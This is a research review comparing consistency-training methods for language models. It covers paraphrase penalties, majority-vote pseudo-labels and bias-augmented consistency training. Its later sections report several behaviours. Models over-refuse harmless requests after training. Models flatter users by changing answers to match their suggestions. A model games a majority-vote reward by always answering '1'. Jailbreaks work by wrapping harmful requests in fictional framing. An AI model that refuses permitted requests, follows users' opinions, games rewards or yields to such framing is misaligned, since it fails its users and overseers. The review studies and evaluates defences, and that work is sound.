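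The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is a more plausible weak point. Sadrieh and Štefánik chose it from six values for each model and loss. PPCL's best value was at the edge of that range on three of the four models, including Qwen3-0.6B, where PPCL did worst. A value outside the range might have worked better.

Sadrieh and Štefánik acknowledge that they didn't tune the penalty weights on the larger models or CoIN's settings on any model, and that fuller tuning might narrow the gaps. They argue that poor tuning can't be the only cause, because both methods did change the quantity they penalise. They also note that they tested only one consistency method and one contrastive method, on models with at most eight billion parameters, and that the test tasks mostly required choosing between fixed options or giving a short answer. Their results therefore provide little evidence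 about long answers or the much larger models that most people now use.

### Punctuation, typos and swapped words

PPCL has also done badly on much smaller changes. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) changed only the formatting of prompts, for example by writing "QUESTION" in capitals, replacing a colon with a dash, or numbering the options with Roman numerals. They compared several robustness methods on eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. In an appendix, they added PPCL's JS term to LoRA training on reformatted prompts. For every model, adding the term led to lower accuracy and a wider spread between formats than the same kind of training without it.

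Plain augmentation was not a strong baseline in this study. Seleznyov and colleagues conclude on their poster that it improved accuracy but not robustness. Both versions were trained for one epoch with default settings, so longer or better-tuned training might have changed either result.

Larger models were less sensitive to prompt format. On ten of the tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues found that the spread between formats averaged 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1, although it still reached 8 to 10 points on individual tasks. Asking the same question in several formats and taking the majority answer reduced the averages for the two larger models to 2.8 and 1.8 points. This needs no training, but the developer pays for several runs per question.

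A penalty on internal states worked better in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025), by Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues. They misspelled or replaced words in task instructions, searching for the changes that most reduced performance. For example, "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text" became "Estimating the emotion of the given text". They then trained Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, an older and smaller model from Google, to make the middle-layer state for a perturbed text similar to the state for the clean text. The training pairs came from different datasets than the test tasks.

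This alignment reduced the PDR by 33.8%, and accuracy on clean instructions barely changed (from 80.1% to 79.8%), so the recovery came from better results on perturbed instructions. This is evidence that consistency training can carry over to new tasks. However, the kinds of perturbation were familiar, because the training pairs included changes made by the same two attack programs that Agrawal and colleagues used in the tests. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's experiment, the models were not trained on the kinds of perturbation used to test them.

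Agrawal and colleagues didn't test plain augmentation, so their results can't show whether alignment was better than training on perturbed instructions with correct answers. They did get better results than alignment by having the model correct the instruction before following it. Prompting the model to do this removed 41.7% of the PDR without any training, and fine-tuning it to make the corrections, then running the correction step repeatedly, removed 59.2%. Correction suits typos and odd word choices, but it is less useful when both wordings are good English, as with Sadrieh and Štefánik's templates.

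### New wordings of familiar tasks

Augmentation looks much stronger when the task is familiar and only the wording is new. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) had ten language models write prompts for four reasoning and reading tests. They used 400 of the prompts for training and held back 50 for testing. Their method, prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, trains on a randomly chosen prompt for a few steps, then switches to another. Sadrieh and Štefánik modelled their one-at-a-time schedule on this method.

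After ordinary fine-tuning, a one-word difference between two prompts could reduce accuracy from 86.27% to 66.93%, which showed the need for such a method. The table compares LLaMA3-8B trained on a single prompt with the same model trained on many. All scores are on the 50 unseen prompts. The variation is the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts, and both columns are averages over five test sets.

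| Training prompts | Accuracy | Variation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | 81.86% | 4.78 |
| One, selected by an automatic search | 83.32% | 3.61 |
| Many, switching every four steps | 87.46% | 1.34 |

The last row is the method's default setting. Wei and colleagues report 87.57% in their main comparison, where the individual scores match the best setting for each test set. Switching prompts after one, two, four or eight steps made little difference, with averages between 86.87% and 87.46%.

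Wei and colleagues also found that about ten good prompts were usually enough, and adding more helped little. This weakens the practical case for a penalty that needs fewer copies, since a developer can easily write ten templates for a task. But they didn't compare their method with a consistency penalty or with ordinary shuffling. The same ten models wrote the training and test prompts, so the unseen prompts probably resembled those used in training.

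*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports that models trained on heavily perturbed instructions tended to do better on both standard and noisy prompts.

More recent work trains models on paraphrases of individual questions. Choi gave each model a question with a paraphrase, and trained it to restate the question, rephrase it and check that the same option still held before answering. On general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 79.8%, and its consistency score rose from 2.186 to 2.629. The score is logarithmic, and this rise means that the typical variation in accuracy between paraphrases fell from about 22 points to 16. Qwen3-4B improved on both measures in general knowledge and mathematics. On mathematics, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 34.4% to 40.5%, but its consistency fell slightly.

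Llama's gain in consistency is probably overstated. Choi built the test from questions that Llama answered reliably in some wordings but not in others. Almost any further training would change which questions it answers inconsistently, so it would look more consistent on questions selected for its earlier inconsistency. The gains for Qwen and Mistral don't have this problem.

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause another model to answer wrongly. A third model checked that the meaning was unchanged. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these paraphrases of simple factual questions. They tested it on up to eight paraphrases of each question, including some from DeepSeek-V3, which had not written any of the training data. They did not train on PopQA, a separate set of factual questions.

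| Questions, paraphrased by DeepSeek-V3 | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as training | Correct on every paraphrase | 5.72% | 18.33% |
| Same dataset as training | Correct on at least one | 42.03% | 35.96% |
| PopQA | Correct on every paraphrase | 6.09% | 10.62% |
| PopQA | Correct on at least one | 26.47% | 24.49% |

The model became much more reliable on some facts and lost its occasional correct answers on others. Its average accuracy over individual paraphrases still rose, by 4.7 points on the training dataset and 2.0 on PopQA. Robustness therefore transferred to a new paraphraser and a new dataset, but the gain in questions the model answered correctly every time fell from 12.6 points to 4.5. The tasks were very similar, since both datasets consist of questions with short factual answers.

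Neither Choi nor Yu and colleagues compared their models with ones fine-tuned only on the original questions, so part of the improvement may come from fine-tuning on the task rather than from the paraphrases.

### Why these results differ from the original ones

Qiang and colleagues found that PPCL beat augmentation with the same number of copies in all eighteen comparisons on voice commands. That result and the later ones can both be right, because their experiments differed from the later ones in several ways that favoured the penalty.

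The most important difference is probably how familiar the test tasks and perturbations were. Qiang and colleagues tested on the same task and the same kinds of perturbation as in training. On familiar tasks, Sadrieh and Štefánik's results also tend to favour PPCL. On Llama3.1-8B, PPCL outscored the shuffled shared-answer templates at seven of eight checkpoints, by an average of about two points, but was behind at the last one. The two runs had different learning rates, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result fits the divergence figures, where PPCL's small advantage on three of the models shrank or vanished on new tasks.

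Copies were also scarcer in the voice-assistant study's small sets, where many commands had no copies at all. Sadrieh and Štefánik trained on each example in every available template, which meant about five shared-answer templates per dataset in the PPCL runs. Yang and colleagues' theory predicts that a penalty helps most when copies are scarce, so the benefit should be smaller in a comparison with plenty of templates.

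Differences in tuning probably contributed too. The voice-assistant study fitted the weights to each dataset, which may have overstated PPCL's benefit. The later studies did less tuning and may have understated it.

The later studies also used a slightly different penalty, which compared average outputs and so ignored the order of the tokens in a longer answer. PPCL's clearest advantage over a large augmented set was on synonym slots, where Qiang and colleagues compared the outputs label by label.

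Finally, the original advantage was small in absolute terms. On intents, it probably averaged little more than a point of accuracy, which would be hard to detect among templates whose scores differ by 20 points or more.

None of the later studies varied the number of copies both with and without the penalty. They show that PPCL is rarely worth adding when a developer already has several templates and the tasks will change, but they don't test its original claimed advantage, which was performing as well with far fewer copies. Testing that would require a training run with one or two templates per dataset, scored on both familiar and unseen tasks.

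## Can consistency be trained without correct answers?

Consistency can be trained without correct answers, but a consistency penalty is not enough by itself. Computing the cross-entropy loss on a perturbed prompt requires the correct answer, whereas a penalty such as the JS divergence only compares two of the model's own outputs. A company with a million logged requests and nobody to label them could therefore reword each request and train the model to treat both versions alike. Ordinary augmentation would not work there because it would have no target answers to train on.

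Xie and colleagues still had a few labelled reviews, and the "JS only" runs had labels for the clean commands. Training without any labels creates a new problem.

### Collapse to a single answer

Suppose three models take a test of yes-or-no questions where half the correct answers are "yes". One answers every question correctly, one always answers "yes", and one always gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The JS divergence between two wordings of a question is zero for all three, so the penalty is the same for the good model as for the useless ones. Its gradient is also zero, so the penalty doesn't move a model away from a useless solution once it has reached one.

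Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. When they asked "Is there pleural effusion?" about one chest X-ray, the probability of "yes" (against "no") was over 99.9%. When they asked "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same thing, it fell to about 35%.

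They first trained the model with only a symmetric KL penalty, the average of the KL divergences in both directions. Within one epoch, the model answered "Yes" to every question, and accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%. They argue that a constant answer is easier to learn than a correct one because the model can ignore both the image and the question.

They then added the cross-entropy losses on both wordings, with equal weight:

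½·KL(c‖p) + ½·KL(p‖c) + L_C + L_P

This method is PPCL with a symmetric KL divergence in place of the JS divergence. LoRA adapters were trained for three epochs on 500 pairs of questions, then tested on 158 other questions with equal numbers of each answer.

| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection of X-rays | Questions whose answer changed | 14.6% | 4.4% |
| Same collection of X-rays | Accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% |
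| PadChest, a Spanish collection | Questions whose answer changed | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| PadChest, a Spanish collection | Accuracy | 66.4% | 69.4% |

The number of unstable questions in the first test fell from 23 to 7, which is unlikely to be chance, while the accuracy changes are small enough to be noise. The trained model said "Yes" 76 times and "No" 82 times, so it had not collapsed. But Sadanandan and Behzadan don't report a run with only the cross-entropy losses, which already discourage disagreement. The study therefore shows that labels prevent collapse, but not how much the KL penalty contributed to the improvement.

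This fix also requires a correct answer for every training pair, which removes the method's main attraction. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, suggest avoiding such degenerate solutions either by training on an ordinary objective at the same time or by limiting how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. The second approach needs no labels.

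### Swarm distillation

*Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2022) introduced swarm distillation, an early label-free method. It relied on limiting the model's drift and on a rule for when to stop training. The method put each unlabelled example into every available template, shuffled the predictions, and trained the model under each template to reproduce a prediction it had made under another. Each template served as both teacher and student, with a stop-gradient on the teacher's side.

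To limit drift, they trained only a small LoRA adapter. To decide when to stop, they used Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement between templates with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the probability that two predictions match if the model picks answers at random in its usual proportions. Suppose a model says "yes" half the time and its predictions from different templates match 80% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.6. If the model drifts to saying "yes" 95% of the time, agreement might rise to 92%, but chance agreement rises to 90.5% and kappa falls to about 0.16. Zhou and colleagues kept the version of the model from just before kappa began to decline steadily.

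They tested this on T0-3B, a three-billion-parameter model trained on many other tasks written as prompts. The table gives accuracy on four of their eleven datasets, with the model's outputs averaged over all templates.

| Dataset and task | Original model | Penalty alone | With LoRA | With LoRA and stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 64.6% | 59.6% | 54.0% | 75.2% |
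| COPA: choose the likelier cause or effect | 78.0% | 54.0% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Story Cloze: choose the right ending | 86.5% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 87.3% |
| WSC: what does the pronoun refer to? | 69.2% | 36.5% | 36.5% | 58.3% |

Without either safeguard, accuracy fell on all eleven datasets, and the model collapsed on nearly all of them. With both, accuracy rose on nine. The stopping rule, which is based on kappa, failed on WSC, where it selected a bad version of the model even though the model had improved partway through training.

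Zhou and colleagues also trained each template on its own predictions, to test whether the gain came from consistency or from making the model more confident. On RTE, this self-training left accuracy at 64.9%, so almost all of the gain came from the exchange between templates. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, self-training raised accuracy from 27.8% to 32.5%, and swarm distillation raised it only slightly more, to 34.2%.

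The method did worse on chat models. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) applied it to three Llama-2 chat models and tested them on open-ended requests, each worded eleven ways. GPT-4 Turbo judged each response against one of its own, and a model's score is the estimated percentage of these comparisons it won.

| Model | Average over wordings | Worst wording | Standard deviation |
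|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 19.52 → 19.31 | 5.42 → 3.89 | 13.32 → 12.72 |
| Llama-2-13b | 23.97 → 22.09 | 4.83 → 5.99 | 16.25 → 14.30 |
| Llama-2-70b | 29.18 → 26.44 | 9.38 → 7.99 | 15.61 → 14.83 |

The spread in performance across wordings narrowed for every model, but average performance also fell, and performance on the worst wording improved for only one model. Cao and colleagues think the models were overfitting to their own outputs, which may be noisier or of lower quality than their original training data. They didn't test this explanation.

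Combining the wordings when the model answers, without any training, improved the worst case more. This method averages the next-token probabilities over all eleven wordings, so every wording gets the same response. Llama-2-70b then scored 31.36 whichever wording the user chose, above its previous average. The 13b model's score dropped to 17.26, though, and the method multiplies the computation needed for each response.

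### Voting with five templates

*Flip-Flop Consistency*, by Hejabi and colleagues, addresses a flaw in swarm distillation, which pulls every template towards an average that includes templates with wrong answers. It instead trains the model on the answer that wins a vote among the templates, and pulls uncertain or dissenting templates towards confident ones.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a statement follows from a passage by answering "yes", "no" or "unclear". Each answer is a single token, and no other token has any probability. Under five templates, the model gives these invented probabilities.

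| Template | Yes | No | Unclear | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Yes |
| B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes |
| C | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | Yes |
| D | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | No |
| E | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Unclear |

"Yes" wins with three votes out of five. The method requires more than half the votes, so it would skip an example whose votes split two, two and one.

The pseudo-label loss treats "yes" as the correct answer and averages the cross-entropy over all five templates, which gives 0.794 here. Templates D and E contribute most because "yes" has the lowest probabilities under them. This part is ordinary augmentation with the model's own majority answer in place of a human label.

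Next, the method ranks the templates that voted "yes" by their margin, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of the next best answer. The margins are 1.67 for A, 1.25 for B and 0.25 for C. If the developer caps the confident group at two, the group is A and B, whose average output is (0.75, 0.175, 0.075). A KL penalty pulls C, D and E towards that average. C is included even though it voted "yes", because its margin is the smallest of the three. Swarm distillation would pull all five templates towards (0.50, 0.32, 0.18), which would greatly lower the probability A gives to "yes".

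A JS penalty also reduces the difference between A and B. If the predictions from all the templates agree with high confidence, the method drops the KL penalty and keeps only the pseudo-label loss and the JS penalty.

Both penalties usually have small weights. With Hejabi and colleagues' settings for COPA, the penalties would make up less than 2% of the total loss in this example. With the settings for RTE, which also allow three templates in the confident group, they would make up about a quarter.

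### How much did the divergence terms add?

Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on each of the eleven datasets that Zhou and colleagues had used, with 4 to 15 templates per dataset. They measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen templates give the same answer. In the five-template example, agreement would be 30%, because three of the ten possible pairs match. The results are averages over the datasets.

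| Training | Mean F1 | Agreement | Standard deviation of F1 across templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 66.9% | 10.0 |
| Swarm distillation | 48.9 | 66.5% | 9.6 |
| Pseudo-label loss alone | 55.9 | 78.6% | 7.0 |
| Full method | 56.5 | 78.5% | 6.7 |

The full method raised agreement by 11.62 points and F1 by 8.94. The pseudo-label loss alone raised them by 11.68 and 8.36, so the divergence terms added 0.58 points of F1 but did not improve average agreement, even though they directly penalise disagreement.

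The effect of the divergence terms varied by dataset. On HellaSwag, they raised agreement by 4.6 points and F1 by 2.6, about two-fifths of the total F1 gain from adding them. On the second and third rounds of ANLI, a harder test of whether one statement follows from another, they lowered agreement by 2.9 and 3.7 points. Nearly all of the overall improvement came from the vote. Hejabi and colleagues report no error bars, so a difference of half a point in the average could be noise.

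Swarm distillation had almost no effect in this comparison, unlike on T0-3B. That older model scored close to chance on several of these datasets, which may have left more room for a weak training signal to help.

The improvement in F1 is evidence against collapse, and so are the model's internal states on RTE just before it answers. After training, the states for examples with the same correct label were closer together, and the two labels' groups were further apart. If the model had collapsed, one would expect the two groups to merge.

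The same method raised agreement by 14.21 points and F1 by 7.98 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so the benefit isn't specific to one family of models.

However, both studies still used some labels. Hejabi and colleagues chose the settings separately for each dataset and picked the best version of each model by its F1 on up to 1,000 labelled validation examples per dataset. Picking models this way would tend to reject a collapsed one. Zhou and colleagues tuned their settings on labelled examples from one dataset but chose when to stop training without labels, which is a harder test. Neither study includes a model trained on the correct answers with the same templates, so the results don't show how much performance a developer gives up by using votes instead.

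### New templates and new datasets

To test models on unfamiliar templates, Hejabi and colleagues trained on the first five templates for RTE and tested on the other five. For each round of ANLI, they trained on the first five or ten of fifteen templates and tested on the last five. Performance and agreement on the held-out templates generally improved with more training templates, although results on the third round of ANLI dipped slightly with ten.

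They also trained on one dataset and tested on the others, for 80 pairs. F1 rose in 74 pairs and agreement rose in 64. The average gains were 7.61 points for F1 and 7.49 for agreement. Training on COPA raised F1 on the other datasets by an average of 11.84 points, while training on HellaSwag raised it by 2.81.

This looks much better than PPCL's results on unseen tasks, but the baselines differ. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared PPCL with models they had already fine-tuned on several templates, while these gains are over a model with no further training. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the general style of the questions, which ordinary fine-tuning could also provide. The choice of sources also favoured the method. Hejabi and colleagues left out the three datasets on which it had worked badly, though they kept them as tests, and three of the remaining eight sources were rounds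 of ANLI.

### When the majority is wrong

A majority vote across templates helps when each template gives the right answer more often than the wrong one. If five templates each had an independent 70% chance of giving the right answer to a yes-or-no question, the majority would be right 84% of the time. With fifteen templates, it would be right 95% of the time. But if each template had only a 40% chance, going from five to fifteen would lower the majority's accuracy from 32% to 21%.

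Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error. They study votes over repeated answers to a single prompt. If ρ is the chance that one answer is correct and m is the number of votes, then for a question with two possible answers, the chance that the vote misses the model's usual favourite is at most

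exp(−2m·(ρ − ½)²)

More votes shrink this error quickly, but they don't help when the answer the model gives most often is wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that the votes generally can't reveal this problem, because a model can give a wrong answer as consistently as a right one. Templates add some variety that repeated answers lack, but the same model reads all of them, so its mistakes across templates are not independent either.

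The majority labels in *Flip-Flop Consistency* varied widely in quality. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a strict majority on 93.9% of the validation examples. The F1 of those labels was 92.8 on COPA and 83.1 on RTE, but only 37.8 on HellaSwag and 1.2 on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

Training on the poor HellaSwag labels with the pseudo-label loss alone still raised the model's F1 from 35.4 to 67.6. On WiC, F1 fell from 11.5 to 9.7 with the same loss, while agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.2%. The labels' error rate alone can't explain this difference.

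A likely explanation is that scattered errors partly cancel out. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model for matching its own majority answer on mathematics problems. Each update combines gradients from many problems. If wrong labels push in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while correct labels push in a shared direction and add up. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, and the combined update still made correct responses more likely on 82% of them.

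In their tests, randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct labels left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share by a rule based on response length destroyed it. By this explanation, HellaSwag's wrong votes may have been scattered, since the correct option can be in any of four positions. On WiC, an F1 of 1.2 suggests that the model gave the same answer to almost every question, so its errors all shifted the update in the same direction. Neither study tested this explanation on these datasets, and Wilson and colleagues found that training on correct answers still produced a better final model.

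Shared errors can grow if the model's majority votes keep supplying the labels as it learns. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on majority votes among its own answers to mathematics problems until it answered nearly every one with "1". Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of problems whose answer was 1. This is the same collapse as in the X-ray study, so a pseudo-label loss doesn't rule it out. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and finds that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder.

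Stricter voting rules reduce the risk of training on a wrong majority answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if it has enough support and a clear lead over the runner-up. A three-to-two vote would count as a strict majority in Flip-Flop Consistency, but its lead could be too small here. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses the answers to a reworded question as the pseudo-label for the original, and vice versa. This usually worked better than ordinary voting, even when the ordinary method trained on both sets of questions, so exchanging the labels helped beyond the effect of adding new wordings.

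None of these rules can identify an error that the model makes confidently under every wording. WiC would pass a strict test of consensus, since 99.6% of its validation examples had a majority answer. A small labelled sample would reveal the problem beforehand, and the developer could also use it to choose when to stop training.

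## Does it help against user opinions and adversarial framing?

Consistency training helps against both user opinions and adversarial framing, sometimes greatly, but it can also make a model refuse harmless requests or lose unrelated abilities. A model is sycophantic when it changes its answer to agree with the user. Adversarial framing, or jailbreaking, adds text such as a fictional scenario to a harmful request so that the model complies with something it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the model responds well to the clean prompt and should ignore the added cue, so its clean response can serve as the training target without any human labels.

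### Training a model on its own clean responses

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced BCT in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer multiple-choice questions, then added a sentence to each in which the user suggests one of the options, and fine-tuned the model to give its original response anyway. They picked the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes right and the model couldn't succeed just by rejecting it.

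The training set had 10,000 such pairs, half of them with step-by-step reasoning, and 10,000 ordinary instructions with the model's own responses. A control model was trained on the same kind of responses but with clean prompts, to separate the effect of consistency from that of further fine-tuning.

Chua and colleagues measured the effect of most cues with the biased reasoning rate, which is how much more often a model picks a particular wrong answer when a cue points to it. For two cues, the "Are you sure?" follow-up and the order of two responses, they counted how often the model changed its answer. Most of the test questions came from datasets the model had not trained on.

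| Cue | Original model | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Earlier example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two responses to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| **Average of the eight cues not used in training** | 43% | 38% | 27% |

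BCT reduced the bias from suggested answers by 86%, and the bias from unfamiliar cues by 37% on average. The control accounts for 5 of the 16 points in the reduction on unfamiliar cues. The training data used 64 variants of the user's suggestion, written by GPT-4. With only one wording, the reduction on unfamiliar cues fell to 20%.

BCT did not help with the order of the responses, perhaps because reordering adds no text for the model to learn to ignore. It also did not make the model more consistent across benign paraphrases of a question.

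Accuracy on clean questions fell slightly, from 62.9% for the original model to 61.5%. The control scored 61.1%, so ordinary fine-tuning explains the loss. Accuracy fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, because a model that has learned to disregard the user's text will do worse when that text is part of the task.

### Why BCT is also a consistency penalty

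BCT looks like plain data augmentation, because it minimises the cross-entropy loss on perturbed prompts and adds no other term. The target is what makes it a consistency method. Let q be the original model's distribution over whole responses to the clean prompt, and p the trained model's distribution over responses to the perturbed prompt. BCT samples a response y from q and minimises −ln p(y), the form in which *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss. Averaged over all the responses that q could produce, this is

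−Σ q(y)·ln p(y) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of q, which measures how varied the original model's responses are. The original model is frozen, so H(q) is constant, and minimising the cross-entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the clean output to the perturbed one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same identity for training one model on another's outputs.

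In the earlier voice-command example, if q is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and p is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the cross-entropy is 1.033 nats, made up of 0.639 from the entropy and 0.394 from the KL divergence. Training on a human label would push the probability of the correct reading towards 1, whereas BCT pushes it only towards 0.8, the probability the original model gave it.

In principle, the frozen target also guards against collapse. KL(q‖p) is zero only when p equals q, so a constant answer gets a high loss unless the original model already gave it. But BCT copies the original model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* found that training can amplify sycophancy if the original model's clean responses are already sycophantic.

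In practice, the equivalence is approximate. A developer usually samples one response per prompt, and *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes training on sampled tokens as a Monte Carlo approximation to the KL divergence, which is an estimate from random draws. The responses must also be sampled according to the model's own probabilities, as they were for Chua and colleagues. If the developer always takes the most probable token, the target becomes a single fixed response, and the loss keeps falling until the model gives that response a probability of 1. This makes the model more certain than the original. Filtering the responses, for example to keep only refusals, also changes the target distribution.

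### Aligning internal states instead

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that needs no responses at all. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the residual stream, the list of numbers that a model keeps for each token and updates at every layer. Its loss is the average, over layers and token positions, of

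‖h(perturbed) − h₀(clean)‖²

Here h is the residual stream of the model in training, and h₀ is that of the original model, held fixed with a stop-gradient.

They first tested whether matching these states would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, questions with a wrong suggestion and overwrote its internal states on the prompt with those from the clean version, a technique called activation patching. Patching every layer raised the rate at which the model avoided the suggested answer from 49% to 86%, while patching only one layer raised it to 65%. Patching every layer simulates a model with zero ACT loss. The remaining errors may be ordinary mistakes, or they may come from the suggestion's influence during the response, when patching had stopped.

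A cue makes one prompt longer than the other, so their token positions don't line up. When Irpan and colleagues trained on all positions, the model's behaviour diverged. They therefore compare only the longest run of tokens that both prompts share at the end. If the user's opinion comes before the question, this matching suffix covers the whole question. If the cue comes last, the suffix may contain only the marker that ends the prompt, which leaves ACT few tokens to train on.

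Training with ACT raised Gemma 2 2B's rate of avoiding the suggestion from 48.9% to 64.0%, only about two-fifths of the improvement seen in the patching test.

### Results on user opinions

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger commercial model whose step-by-step reasoning they switched off. They reused the datasets from Chua and colleagues, but the user always suggested a wrong answer. They tested the models on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

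They also tested two alternatives. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another, here its response to the clean prompt over the one it gave with the cue present. The other was ordinary fine-tuning on targets from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each table cell gives the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, then its accuracy on clean questions.

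| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% / 61.0% | 67.8% / 81.4% | 86.0% / 90.3% |
| Targets from GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.8% / 52.8% | 73.0% / 79.7% | 81.4% / 66.4% |
| DPO | 72.0% / 60.9% | 72.5% / 82.9% | 73.0% / 89.6% |
| ACT | 64.0% / 58.6% | 80.1% / 83.3% | 86.7% / 87.8% |
| BCT | 61.7% / 61.6% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% |

BCT and ACT worked about equally well on the Gemma models. On Gemini, BCT gained three points and ACT's gain was within the margin of error, partly because Gemini already rarely followed the suggestion. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic.

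The suggestion was wrong in both training and testing, so these results can't distinguish a model that ignores the user's opinion from one that has learned to avoid whatever the user proposes. They also don't show whether the model would still use a correct hint. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) concludes that such training doesn't teach a model which cues to follow.

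### Results on adversarial framing

For adversarial framing, Irpan and colleagues kept only the examples in which the model refused the clean request but complied with the framed one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model, each with a refusal as the target. They tested on two sets of framed harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and on two sets of harmless requests that look harmful, XSTest and WildJailbreak. Another copy of Gemini judged the responses. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

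| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Targets from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

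On average over the two tests, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time with BCT, 38.1% with ACT and 57.5% without training. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests. It answered 75.5% of them, compared with 88.3% for ACT and about 94% for the untrained model.

The over-refusal is real, but it's hard to tell how much of it would occur in ordinary use. The harmless requests are designed to look suspicious, and there are only 191 of them, so the 95% interval for BCT's 75.5% runs from 66.5% to 83.8%. Irpan and colleagues also chose the settings that best balanced safety and helpfulness on separate data, and some milder BCT settings blocked fewer attacks but refused less. They expect that the standard practice of adding harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data would reduce the problem, but they didn't test it.

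ACT was weaker on some models than on others. On Gemma 2 27B, it reduced the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5% without increasing refusals. On the newer Gemma 3 27B, it reduced the rate only from 76.4% to 56.3%, while BCT reduced it to 11.0%. Training Gemini with both losses gave nearly the same results as BCT alone, possibly because ACT's loss had a very small weight.

The two methods also change a model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to resist user opinions, BCT increased the distance between the model's internal states on clean and perturbed prompts, while ACT barely lowered the cross-entropy loss on the clean responses. A model can evidently give the same answer to two prompts while processing them differently.

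### Do the targets have to be fresh?

Irpan and colleagues give two reasons not to train a new model on responses that an older model wrote, although reusing them could save effort. The developer's rules about what to refuse may have changed since the responses were written, in which case the new model would learn an outdated policy. The older model may also be less capable, and training on its responses could pass on its weaknesses.

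The evidence for the second concern is mixed. In the user-opinion tests, targets from GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced Gemini's accuracy on clean questions from 90.3% to 66.4%, while BCT's fresh targets reduced it by about one point. In the adversarial-framing tests, the older targets came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation back. The model trained on them answered more of the harmless requests than the BCT model did (87.5% against 73.1% on WildJailbreak), but it also let more attacks through.

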